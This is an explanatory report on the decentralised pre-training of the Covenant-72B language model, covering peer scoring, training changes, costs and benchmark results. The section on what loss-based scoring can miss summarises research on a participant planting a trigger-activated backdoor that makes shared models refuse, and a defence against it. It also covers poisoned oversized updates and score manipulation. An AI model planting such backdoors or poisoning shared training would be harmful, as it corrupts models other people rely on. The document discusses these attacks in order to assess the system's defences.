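The designers chose the exponent 2 so that an owner with ten chips would earn more by running one strong peer than ten weak ones. This works only if the strong peer scores far enough above the minimum. If ten weak peers each score 1 above it, they contribute 10 × 1² = 10 to the sum, so one strong peer must score more than √10, about 3.2, above it to earn more. Ratings come from rankings, not from the amount of computing, so ten times the chips may not put a peer 3.2 times as far above the minimum.

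Squaring also makes the penalties more severe. If the lowest score is zero, a peer whose score is cut to 24% of its original value keeps less than 6% of its weight in the payment formula. The best peer's share can also fall when a worse peer joins, even though the best peer's work is as good as before. Suppose a new peer arrives with a score 3 below the previous minimum. The best peer is now 6 above the lowest score instead of 3, but the other existing peers have also gained 3 relative to the lowest, so the best peer's share falls from 64% to 42%.

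The scores also determine whose updates enter the model. Only the highest-scoring peers' updates are included, up to a fixed number of peers, and all are weighted equally. Payments depend on several validators' scores, but the validator with the largest stake publishes the list of updates to use.

### The first live test

Covenant AI first used Gauntlet to train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join. Each round used the 15 best peers' updates, and validators evaluated 5 peers. The peers produced their updates with DeMo, since this was before SparseLoCo. The peers' owners received a training script with a target of about 400,000 tokens per round, but a single Nvidia H100 chip could process more in that time.

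As a control, the designers trained a model in the ordinary way with AdamW. Each of its 15 workers processed 400,000 tokens per round, and together they processed 120 billion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on tests of choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag), everyday physical knowledge (PIQA) and school science (ARC-Easy). It also includes published results for a DeMo model of similar size trained on different text.

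| Model | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW control | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

Templar-1B and the control score about the same. PIQA and ARC-Easy have about two thousand questions each, so chance could produce differences of half a point. Open participation therefore did not ruin the model, which was uncertain beforehand.

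The comparison is much weaker evidence about efficiency, because nobody knows how much text the peers processed, and the upper estimate is two thirds more than the control used. The peers probably went beyond the supplied script, since Learn Bittensor warns that owners who used the default code unchanged could not keep their places. The designers also had no comparable run without Gauntlet, so they could not measure how much the scoring contributed.

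Templar-1B's loss fell faster than the control's in the first half of the run. The designers suggest that peers processed more text or adjusted their settings to lower the loss immediately. A drawback of LossScore is that it measures an update's immediate benefit, and the settings that lower the loss fastest at first are not always best for the finished model. A lower learning rate, for example, often reduces the loss at once but slows later progress. The control had caught up on the tests by the end, which would fit the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

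### What changed for Covenant-72B

According to Learn Bittensor, somebody had already disrupted the whole of subnet 3 on Christmas Day, probably in 2024, by sending updates with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours on repairs and strengthened the defences. For Templar-1B, the software rescaled all updates to the same length before adding them together, and then kept only the sign of each entry in the total. Without the rescaling, one huge update could still have determined most of the signs.

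SparseLoCo uses the size of the average update as well as its signs, so in the Covenant-72B run the software scaled each update relative to the median length of the round's updates. Suppose that 19 updates have length 1 and one has length 1,000. In a plain average, the large one would overwhelm the rest. Scaled to the median length of 1, it counts for one twentieth. Attackers would need to send close to half of the updates to move the median far.

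In the Covenant-72B report, Lidin and colleagues describe the test for copying slightly differently. A peer receives a negative score if its update lowers the loss more on random text than on its assigned text. The original formula already recorded −1 in that case, so this could be a stricter rule or only a shorter description of the old one. If the 0.75 penalty stayed the same, it would improve negative scores, raising −0.4 to −0.3, for example. That hardly matters in practice, because a peer with a negative score is unlikely to be selected. More importantly, the peers' assigned texts could now overlap. This weakens the test somewhat, because an update copied from a peer with the same passages would look more like honest work.

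Covenant AI also adjusted the system so that slightly more peers submitted updates than a round could use, which kept a replacement ready whenever a peer dropped out. On average, about three in ten submissions went unused, which the report attributes to failed checks and low-quality updates, including some that looked copied.

Templar Research reports that during training, peers sometimes fell out of step with the shared model or uploaded at the wrong time, and that it revised the rewards to discourage this. Peers could also fall out of step when the validator's machine ran out of memory, which sometimes happened with a model of this size. When owners found ways to process text faster, the team usually noticed and shortened the time allowed for each round. Competition between owners thus made the whole run faster, and the shorter rounds made it easier to estimate how many tokens the peers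 had processed.

### What scoring by loss can miss

Gauntlet's designers concede that a peer might do harm that the scoring fails to detect, and that a single bad update might enter the average before the peer's score falls.

The second follows from evaluating only some of the peers. If a validator evaluates 5 of 25 peers per round, each waits five rounds on average for its turn, and until then only the quick checks can lower its score. Scaling reduces the damage, because one of 20 equally weighted updates supplies only a twentieth of the step. But scaling limits an update's length but doesn't change its direction, so a harmful update of normal size still contributes its full twentieth. The other peers would probably repair ordinary damage in later rounds, because their training keeps lowering the loss.

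Harm that hardly affects the loss is harder to detect. The loss is an average over ordinary text, so an update could change the model's behaviour on a few rare inputs and still score well. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such a change among organisations that adapt a shared model by exchanging small sets of added parameters. One participant could plant a backdoor that made the others' models refuse to answer when a prompt contained a secret trigger, and behave normally otherwise. The same team built a defence that lets participants detect and reject such additions without knowing the trigger. Their experiments show why a good score on random web text is weak evidence that an update is harmless, but they had no validators and did not involve training a model from scratch, so they don't establish how easily someone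 could do this under Gauntlet.

Scores can also be unfair without any damage to the model. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) found that a participant could inflate its own score or lower a rival's. They assumed that the cheating participant knew the data used for scoring and could see the others' updates, and they simulated only five participants with small models. A participant who inflated its own score improved the model, because it raised the score by lowering the model's loss. They therefore treat this as an attack on fair pay rather than on the model.

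Another of their experiments is more troubling for Gauntlet, because no participant was manipulating scores. They gave the five participants increasingly bad data, from entirely correct labels for the first to entirely random labels for the fifth. Scores based on the change in loss did not follow data quality. With plain averaging, the participant with three quarters of its labels randomised scored highest, although the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. A score that compared the direction of each participant's update with that of the average update ranked all five correctly. Gauntlet's ratings draw on thousands of rounds, which should remove much of this noise, but the result suggests that validators would benefit from checking direction as well as loss.

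Other researchers check participants' work by repeating part of the training, an approach that Gauntlet's designers rejected. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of a finished model cannot establish that a contractor trained it as agreed. In their system, a committee re-runs randomly chosen parts of the work and compares the gradients, allowing for small numerical differences between chips. The system caught every attack they tried and increased the computation by 14.3%, but it depends on an honest majority in the committee. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a network whose validators also re-run part of a participant's training and check whether the results match.

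These methods can catch deviations that leave the loss unchanged, but they tie participants to a fixed procedure. Gauntlet instead pays owners to improve on the procedure. For example, a peer that trained on twice the required text would rank higher under Gauntlet but fail a strict re-run.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an open run that trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. A single gatekeeping service verified each participant's software before admitting them. Participants needed no personal approval, but they had to run the approved program, and the security of the run depended heavily on the gatekeeper.

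## Running the training: hardware, participation and changes on the way

Covenant AI built Covenant-72B as a Transformer, the usual design for language models, and closely followed Meta's Llama 3. The model has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer uses 64 attention heads to mix in information from earlier tokens, then transforms each token's list separately. During pre-training, the model processed passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, half the length Meta used for Llama 2. Templar Research says it designed the run so that people could compare the result with large open models trained in data centres.

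The published design is detailed enough to check the parameter count. Each layer has 855,654,400 parameters, so the 80 layers have 68.45 billion. Nearly all the rest are in the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers at the input and turn lists back into predictions at the output. Lidin and colleagues write that the input and output share one table, which would make a total of 70.6 billion. The model's download page lists a vocabulary size of 262,144, and two separate tables with that many rows would bring the total to exactly the published 72,747,327,488. Either the tables were separate, or the published total counts a shared table twice.

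Apart from a short final phase, all the text came from DCLM, an open collection of filtered web pages. Covenant AI split it into tokens beforehand and put them online in fixed pieces called shards. Peers downloaded their next shards in the background, so their chips did not have to wait for text. Because the shards were fixed, validators could also identify which passages each peer should have trained on. Gauntlet needs this information to test for copying.

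### Fitting the model into eight chips

Each peer needed at least eight B200 chips, and some owners supplied more. A B200 has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory, so eight have about 1,440. The table shows what a peer had to store if every value took 32 bits. Peers may have kept some values at 16 bits, which would reduce the sizes shown.

| Data | Gigabytes | During the inner steps | While compressing the update |
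|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 291 | on the chips | on the chips |
| Gradients | 291 | on the chips | not needed |
| AdamW's running averages | 582 | on the chips | moved off |
| Error-feedback store | 291 | moved off | on the chips |

Together these take up 1,455 gigabytes, slightly more than the chips can hold, and training also needs room for intermediate results. The peers dealt with this in two ways. First, they used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip keeps only an eighth of every item in the table. When the calculation reaches a layer, the chips send one another the missing parts of that layer and discard them after use. These transfers stay inside the machine, where the links are fast.

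Second, the peers moved data on and off the chips as a round progressed:

1. The peer saves a copy of the shared model outside the chips' memory.
2. It takes 30 inner steps, with AdamW's averages on the chips and the error-feedback store elsewhere.
3. It moves the averages off and the store on, then compresses its update.
4. While the peers exchange updates through their Cloudflare folders, it moves the store off and AdamW's averages back on, then applies the average update.

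SparseLoCo's store therefore took up no chip memory during the inner steps, and part of the swapping happened while the peer was waiting for the network anyway.

### From September to February

Training began on 12 September 2025, with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens. Covenant AI released checkpoints during the run. Templar Research's *Covenant72B* describes the second, taken after 420 billion tokens. The run was still going when the company briefed its supporters on 24 October, according to The TAO Daily's *Covenant Labs Shares Progressive Reports on Community Meet*.

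The end date is less certain. *τemplar (SN3) Milestones*, on the cryptocurrency wiki IQ.wiki, gives 1 February 2026, which may only mean some time in February. The Bittensor press had reported by 9 February that training was complete. The TAO Daily's *TGIF #26* reports that by 23 February the company had nearly finished the further training that followed.

The 142 days from 12 September to 1 February are 51 more than the training rounds account for. The model saved at the end of pre-training is numbered 6,190, counting in rounds. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange, so 6,190 rounds would take 91 days. Without interruption, the run would have ended on 12 December.

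Longer early rounds could explain some of the difference, because Covenant AI shortened the computing time when peers became faster. But rounds would have had to average 33 minutes to fill 142 days. In its update on the first checkpoint, Templar Research reported that communication took 6% of the time. If an exchange already took 70 seconds then, a round lasted about 19 minutes, close to its later length. Stoppages are therefore a likelier explanation for most of the extra weeks. The update describes crashes of the validator's machine and peers falling out of sync with the shared model, but neither it nor the technical report gives the total downtime. Training may also have ended some time before anyone announced it.

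The run may have been well behind the uninterrupted schedule by December. During the NeurIPS machine learning conference in San Diego that month, Covenant AI promised public tests of an "early checkpoint", according to The TAO Daily's *Covenant AI Updates Community Live from NeurIPS Conference*. At 21 minutes a round without breaks, the model would have been almost finished by then. However, the company could have been planning to show an old checkpoint.

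### How many peers took part

On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. The limit was 20, so an average round would have excluded 4.4 updates even if all of them had been good. But an average of 3.1 places stayed empty. The main shortage was therefore of acceptable updates, although averages can hide rounds in which few peers submitted anything.

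At least 70 registered identities contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because a Bittensor identity can pass to a new owner without the count changing. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 owners.

Turnover appears to have been considerable. With 70 identities and 16.9 places filled per round, the average identity contributed to about 1,500 of the 6,190 rounds, or 22 days' worth. A peer that leaves early has less time to send what has built up in its error-feedback store. The average identity would have sent each parameter's entry about 23 times, compared with 97 for a peer that stayed throughout, but 23 is still far more than in the small experiments with SparseLoCo.

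### Two changes to the learning rates

Like most developers, Covenant AI planned to lower the learning rate gradually as training progressed. The inner learning rate, which each peer uses for its own steps, rose from zero to 0.00012 over the first 1,500 steps. It was then to fall to a tenth of that along a cosine curve:

η = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π · p)),

where p goes from 0 at the start of the decline to 1 at its end. Large steps make fast progress early on, and small ones let the model settle at the end.

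The length of such a schedule has to be chosen, but in an open run nobody knows in advance how many peers will take part. With 20 peers, each inner step covers 7.86 million tokens, so 1.2 trillion tokens take about 153,000 steps. With 16.9 peers, a step covers 6.65 million tokens, and the same text takes about 181,000 steps. If the schedule assumes more peers than take part, the learning rate reaches its minimum while much of the text is still unused, and the model learns little from the remaining text.

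This problem became apparent near step 80,000. Lidin and colleagues held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, or 450 rounds, and then let it continue down the same curve. This lengthened the schedule without a sudden jump in the rate. The main phase lasted 183,000 steps, so if this was the only change, the original schedule was about 169,500 steps. That length would suit 1.2 trillion tokens with 18 peers contributing per round, about one more than the actual average.

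The second problem appeared near step 110,000, when the loss and several other measures stopped improving. Covenant AI responded by lowering the outer learning rate α from 1 to 0.65, which shortened each round's shared step by 35%.

A plausible reason this helped is that noise does disproportionate damage when steps are long. Later in training, the useful part of each update gets smaller, so a step length that was once good can become too long. Heavy compression and a changing set of peers would both add noise.

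Lidin and colleagues report that the cut "helped alleviate" the plateau. They do not describe a comparison run that kept α at 1, and lowering a learning rate often reduces the loss immediately, even if it slows later progress. The cut may therefore have been a right response but not the best one. The organisers had to watch the run and intervene because SparseLoCo's settings from small experiments did not work for the large model's entire training run.

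### The final phase on better text

For the last 90 rounds, a phase developers call annealing, Covenant AI replaced most of the web text with a smaller, better collection. The inner learning rate rises briefly and then falls quickly, so the model settles while it learns from the best text. Good text is scarce, and it influences the finished model more when used at the end than when scattered through a trillion tokens of web pages.

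The phase used 14.2 billion tokens, 1.3% of the total, and would have taken about 32 hours at the usual length of a round. About 27% of the text was instructions with answers, 20% was synthetic web text, 15% was code and 13% was mathematics. The remaining 25% was ordinary web text, which Covenant AI included to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. The phase considerably raised the model's score on one broad knowledge test and slightly lowered its scores on several other tests.

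Covenant AI then made the conversational version by training the model on another 14.8 billion tokens, mostly conversations and worked tasks. It lengthened the passages to 4,096 tokens and then to 8,192. Lidin and colleagues say they did this training "offline", which presumably means without the Bittensor peers.

### 1.1 or 1.2 trillion tokens

The Tao Daily reported a total of about 1.2 trillion tokens, while Lidin and colleagues give about 1.1 trillion. Both figures are approximate because nobody could see how much text the peers processed.

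Templar Research estimated the total by multiplying the number of peers by the intended batch size, the passage length and the number of inner steps, then correcting for failed uploads. The uncorrected calculation for the whole run is

16.9 peers × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens × 30 steps × 6,190 rounds ≈ 1.23 trillion.

The published figure of 1.1 trillion tokens is about 11% lower, which would be a reasonable correction for failed uploads. The Tao Daily's figure could be the uncorrected total or the target from September. Either way, 1.1 trillion is the better estimate, though peers that found ways to work faster than the supplied code may have processed more.

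### How efficiently the run used its chips

Because each exchange took 70 seconds, Covenant-72B's peers could compute for 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's participants computed for 82.1% of the time, despite exchanging updates only every 100 steps. They would have computed for only 58% of the time if they had exchanged updates every 30 steps, as Covenant-72B did, and if each exchange had still taken as long. Faster connections probably account for part of Covenant-72B's advantage.

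A high share of computing time doesn't mean that the chips worked at full speed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a peer's 30 steps required

6 × 72.7 billion × 11.8 million tokens ≈ 5.15 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A B200 can perform at most about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so eight of them could perform at most about 2.16 × 10¹⁹ in 20 minutes. Peers that processed the intended amount of text reached an estimated 24% or so of that maximum, and faster peers would have reached a higher percentage.

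*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), a revised version of the SparseLoCo paper, treats 40% of maximum speed as reasonable for such chips. However, it uses a maximum of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is double the true maximum for ordinary training because a B200 reaches it only when it can skip half of the values as zeros. At 40% of that figure, 30 steps would have taken six minutes instead of 20. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the cost of AI models, assumes 15% to 35% of the true maximum for pre-training, so the run's 24% is unremarkable.

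The 94.5% share of time spent computing also looks better because the computing was slow. If the peers had reached 40% of the true maximum, 30 steps would have taken 12 minutes. With the same 70-second exchange, the share would have fallen to 91%, even though the whole run would have been faster.

The larger loss came from updates that did not enter the model, which made up 31% of submissions (7.5 of every 24.4). If every submission came from eight B200s doing the full amount of training, the useful work was about 16% of what the chips could have done. The true loss was probably smaller, because a copied update requires hardly any training. Some of the surplus was also deliberate.

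### An estimate of the cost

Covenant AI has not published how many chip-hours the training took, but the participation figures allow an estimate. The table assumes eight B200s per peer and gives the cost at two rental prices from 2026. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that a market index put a B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later.

| Chips included | B200-hours | At $2.31 | At $4.95 |
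|---|---|---|---|
| Peers whose updates entered the model, 91 days | 295,000 | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |
| All peers that submitted updates, 91 days | 426,000 | $1.0 million | $2.1 million |
| The same peers, renting for all 142 days | 665,000 | $1.5 million | $3.3 million |

The middle row gives the best estimate of what the rounds themselves cost, one to two million dollars. The bottom row would apply if owners kept paying for their machines through every stoppage. The range is approximate because both prices date from after the run. It also leaves out the validators, earlier trials and Covenant AI's staff.

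The same run would probably cost more today. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median November price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation of chips, which includes the B200. At that price, the 426,000 hours in the middle row would cost $2.3 million.

Epoch AI's assumptions allow a rough comparison with a data centre. Training a model of this size on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That would take 169,000 B200-hours in an efficient data centre, with chips running at 35% of their maximum speed, or 395,000 in an inefficient one, at 15%. Counting every peer that submitted updates, the open run used about two and a half times as many chip-hours as the efficient data centre and slightly more than the inefficient one. Covenant AI's method removed the need to put the chips in one place, but it did not reduce the chip-hours needed.

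## Testing the finished model

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B mainly with two models of similar size trained in data centres. The first is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It comes from LLM360, an open research lab that publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints along with its models. Those checkpoints made K2 convenient for comparison, and Templar Research was already using it as the main comparison model in the first progress report. The second is Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens.

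The base model, meaning the version before any training for conversation, took seven multiple-choice tests:

- MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, such as law, medicine and physics.
- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge have school science questions. The Challenge set contains those that simple programs got wrong.
- OpenBookQA has elementary science questions that require combining a fact with common sense.
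- PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.
- HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage.
- WinoGrande asks which of two people or things an ambiguous sentence refers to.

The model does not write its answers. The test software computes how probable the model finds each option and counts the most probable one as its choice. Long answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so on five of the tests the software picks the answer a with the highest value of

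log p(a | question) / length of a.

MMLU and WinoGrande use the plain probability. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answers correctly without worked examples. It also shows Covenant-72B's scores from just before the last 90 rounds, for which Covenant AI switched to better text.

| Test | Covenant-72B before the final phase | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
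| MMLU | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The finished model averages 69.6 over the seven tests, compared with 69.3 for K2 and 71.3 for Llama-2-70B. It scores higher than both models on MMLU and ARC-Easy, and lower than both on OpenBookQA, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, smaller models that approved participants trained over the internet, are far behind, scoring 32.7 and 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing would score 25.

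Some of these gaps could be due to chance. OpenBookQA has 500 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of four or five points is weak evidence. The PIQA gaps of about one point are also too small to interpret. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions and MMLU about 14,000, with standard errors of about 0.4 points, so the gaps on those two tests are more reliable.

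### Where the MMLU lead came from

Before the final phase of training, Covenant-72B was three points behind both rivals on MMLU. That phase used only 1.3% of the training text but raised its MMLU score by 4.6 points, which put it in the lead. No other score moved by more than 0.8 points.

The lead is real. The finished model answers more of the questions correctly, and many developers finish training in this way. But the lead is poor evidence that peers on the internet trained the model as well as a data centre would have, because it appeared only when the training text changed.

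The cause of the jump is also unclear. About 27% of the new text was instructions with answers, and MMLU requires the model to predict the letter of the right answer from four options. The model may have learned facts or become better at this kind of question. The mathematics, the code and the rapid fall in the learning rate could also have helped. Lidin and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately, and they do not describe a check for test questions in the new text. Showing the earlier checkpoint a few worked examples before each question would help show how much of the jump came from familiarity with the format, since the model can learn the format from examples without learning the subject.

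The timing of the comparison also favoured Covenant-72B. LLM360 trained K2 in two stages, and Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B after its final phase with K2 at the end of its first stage. The lead disappears between the chat versions, which come after all of this training. K2-Chat scores 67.9 on MMLU, and Covenant-72B-Chat scores 67.4.

Small details of the test can change a score by as much as Covenant-72B's lead over K2, which is 1.6 points on MMLU. In an earlier table, Templar Research gave K2 an MMLU score of 63.9 at the same point in its training, 1.6 points lower than in the final report. The later tests added a marker that should come at the start of any text given to K2, which may explain the rise.

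A fairer comparison is between the two models after the same number of tokens. K2 scored 50.0 on MMLU after 420 billion tokens and 65.5 after 1.4 trillion. If its score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, then at 1.09 trillion, where Covenant-72B began its final phase, K2 would have had

50.0 + 15.5 × ln(1,090 / 420) / ln(1,400 / 420) ≈ 62.3.

With the older score of 63.9 as the end point, the estimate for K2 is 61.0, compared with 62.5 for Covenant-72B. The curve is based on only two points, and K2's learning rate had presumably not finished falling by then, which would lower its score. Still, the estimate suggests that the models were about level on MMLU before the final phase.

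### Why the comparison cannot isolate the training method

Templar Research also published scores for both models at 420 billion tokens, before either was trained on the special text used at the end of training. Covenant-72B led by 8.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 7.2 on ARC-Easy. It trailed by 2.5 on MMLU and 1.1 on HellaSwag, and the other three gaps were smaller than 1.5 points.

Differences in the training text could easily produce this pattern. Less than half of K2's text came from general web pages. The rest included scientific papers, books, legal documents and code, and LLM360 used its Wikipedia text six times. This mix is closer to the subjects in MMLU than Covenant-72B's main training text, which was all web pages.

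Token counts only approximately measure how much text a model was trained on. Covenant-72B's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries and Llama 2's has 32,000. A larger vocabulary contains more long words and phrases, so each token usually covers more text. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and Llama-2-70B on 2 trillion, but the gap in the amount of text is probably somewhat smaller than those counts suggest.

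Lidin and colleagues stress that Covenant-72B scored well for the amount of computing used to train it. By the usual estimate, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B, 5.5 × 10²³ for K2 and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama-2-70B. Covenant-72B therefore used 43% less computing than Llama-2-70B to reach similar scores. However, K2 was trained on an ordinary cluster, and LLM360 advertises it as better than Llama-2-70B with 35% less computing. Llama-2-70B dates from 2023, and developers had better text and training recipes by the time they trained the other two. Covenant-72B could therefore match Llama-2-70B with less computing even if its training method wasted some.

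A substantial waste of computing could go unnoticed in these scores. According to the formulas of Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo's loss at this scale is about 1.4% higher than that of ordinary training, the same increase as from giving an ordinary run about 25% less computing. Judging by K2's progress between its two checkpoints, training on 25% fewer tokens lowers HellaSwag by about one point and MMLU by three or four. The models' scores at 420 billion tokens already differed by up to eight points, so differences in training text could hide a drop of this size.

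Settling the matter would require a control, a second model of the same size trained on the same text in a data centre. Covenant AI's researchers consider this impractical. At early-2026 rental prices it would cost roughly $0.4 million to $2 million, which is comparable to the cost of the run itself. A partial control would be much cheaper. Someone could take a checkpoint from the middle of the run, continue it for 20 billion tokens once with ordinary training and once with SparseLoCo, and compare the losses. Each continuation would need about 3,000 B200-hours in an efficient data centre. This test would reveal a difference that builds up quickly, but not one that accumulates over the whole run.

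### The developers' reply and their small controls

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled". They hypothesize that Covenant-72B trails on some tests because of its training text and recipe, not because it was trained over the internet. They add that in small experiments using the same text for both, SparseLoCo also improved on AdamW in the areas where Covenant-72B does well.

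The published small experiments support this only in part. The revised SparseLoCo paper, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, gives these scores for models with 2 billion parameters:

| Test | Ordinary training with AdamW | SparseLoCo | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 58.4 | 59.1 | 60.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32.0 | 32.2 | 30.6 |
| HellaSwag | 56.9 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
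| PIQA | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| WinoGrande | 56.6 | 58.6 | 55.6 |

SparseLoCo is ahead on four of the five tests, but those tests have only about 1,200 to 2,400 questions each, and the differences could be due to chance. On HellaSwag, the largest test, SparseLoCo is 1.4 points behind, and Covenant-72B is also behind K2 and Llama-2-70B. With 512 million parameters, however, SparseLoCo was 0.4 points ahead on HellaSwag, so it is not consistently behind. The paper reports no MMLU scores for these small models, so readers cannot use them to check the claimed improvement on MMLU.

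The controls were also easier than the real run, because the workers sent four times the share of their values that Covenant-72B's peers sent. When 16 workers trained a 512-million-parameter model and sent only the real run's share, their loss was 3% higher than in ordinary training if they exchanged values every 15 steps, and 9% higher if they did so every 50. This gap seems to shrink as models grow. Text and recipe could plausibly explain most of the gaps between the finished models, but these experiments don't rule out that the training method made Covenant-72B modestly worse.

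### Fine-tuning for conversation

Covenant AI trained the conversational version in two stages. The first used about two thirds of a collection of chat, code, mathematics, science and tasks for AI agents. The second again mixed in ordinary web text, which made up 20% of the data this time. The researchers left out examples with long written reasoning, which many newer models produce before they answer.

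Covenant-72B-Chat was fine-tuned from the finished base model and has a limit of 8,192 tokens. Lidin and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as "offline", and there is no good reason to doubt them. Reports in the Bittensor press could give the impression that another subnet did this work. The TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* describes how Gradients, the project on subnet 56, turned Covenant-72B into a different conversational model, "Gradients Covenant v1". Gradients started from checkpoints that Covenant AI had published while pre-training was still under way, and extended the maximum passage to 32,000 tokens.

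The Tao Daily also reported in February that participants would compete to improve the model after pre-training. The technical report describes no such contribution to the released version, and Covenant AI's download page, *Covenant-72B-Chat*, lists supervised fine-tuning as the only additional training.

The conversational models took further tests, this time usually with a few worked examples in front of each question.

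| Test | Task | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | Llama-2-70B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 | 30.9 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 22.6 |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks that were hard for older models | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 | 40.4 |
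| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions with more options | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 | 22.9 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 | 40.2 |

Covenant-72B-Chat scored highest of the four models on following instructions and on competition mathematics. Its 19-point lead over K2-Chat on IFEval is far too large to be due to chance. The Llama scores may be too low, because Lidin and colleagues had to test those models without the conversation format that Meta trained them on.

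Covenant-72B-Chat's weak results are in reasoning. It is about 15 points behind K2-Chat on both GSM8K and BBH, and on MuSR it is level with a Llama model a tenth of its size. The GSM8K gap is odd because those are school problems, and the model leads on the competition problems in MATH. Scoring may contribute, since GSM8K answers counted only if they were in a fixed format, while the software used for MATH recognised equivalent answers. The fine-tuning text may also have contained more advanced mathematics than K2-Chat's. These results depend heavily on the fine-tuning, so they are even weaker evidence about the decentralised pre-training than the base model's scores are.

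### Compared with newer open models

By 2025, much smaller open models had reached Covenant-72B's level. Marin Project's *Model Card for Marin 8B* reports a zero-shot MMLU score of 65.9 and a HellaSwag score of 82.3, measured with the same test software. Marin 8B has a ninth of Covenant-72B's parameters, so it takes far less computing power to run.

Training Marin 8B took about 6.1 × 10²³ operations, similar to the 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, but Marin 8B was trained on far more text for its size. It was trained on 12.7 trillion tokens, or about 1,600 per parameter. Covenant-72B was trained on 15 per parameter, somewhat fewer than the 20 that Covenant AI's researchers used in their small experiments. Training a large model on little text can be a reasonable way to get a low loss from a fixed amount of computing, and it suited a project meant to demonstrate training at scale, but it is a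 poor choice for people who have to pay to run the model.

The next table adds larger models. The scores come from Marin Project's *Model Card for Marin 32B* and LLM360's *K2-V2*, the download page for K2's successor.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 65.9 | 82.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 71.9 | 85.9 |
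| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 74.7 | 86.9 |
| K2-V2 | 70 billion | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 75.3 | 83.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 12 billion | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 86.1 | 87.6 |

Some of the other models may have been given worked examples first, but that would explain little of the difference. Examples raised the MMLU scores of Marin 8B and two similar models by only one to two points. K2-V2 is the most useful comparison because its layers have the same dimensions as Covenant-72B's. LLM360 trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as Covenant-72B, and its MMLU score was 74.3 before the later stages of training.

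The gap in reasoning is wider. Covenant-72B-Chat scores 63.9 on GSM8K. LLM360 lists 93.5 for Qwen3 235B, 95.4 for MiniMax-M2 and 96.1 for GLM-4.5 Air, all open models from 2025 that write out their reasoning. The best open models of 2026 are presumably further ahead.

All of Covenant-72B's scores come from its developers, Lidin and colleagues. Clark, who calls the model "a bit old fashioned in 2026", relies on those figures. Others can repeat the measurements because the model is public and the developers name the exact software versions they used.

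### Safety testing

Lidin and colleagues describe no safety tests of the base model or the conversational version, and they mention no training to refuse harmful requests. Their benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions, but not whether the model helps with dangerous requests, produces abusive text or treats groups of people unfairly. Neither version's download page has a section on risks or limitations.

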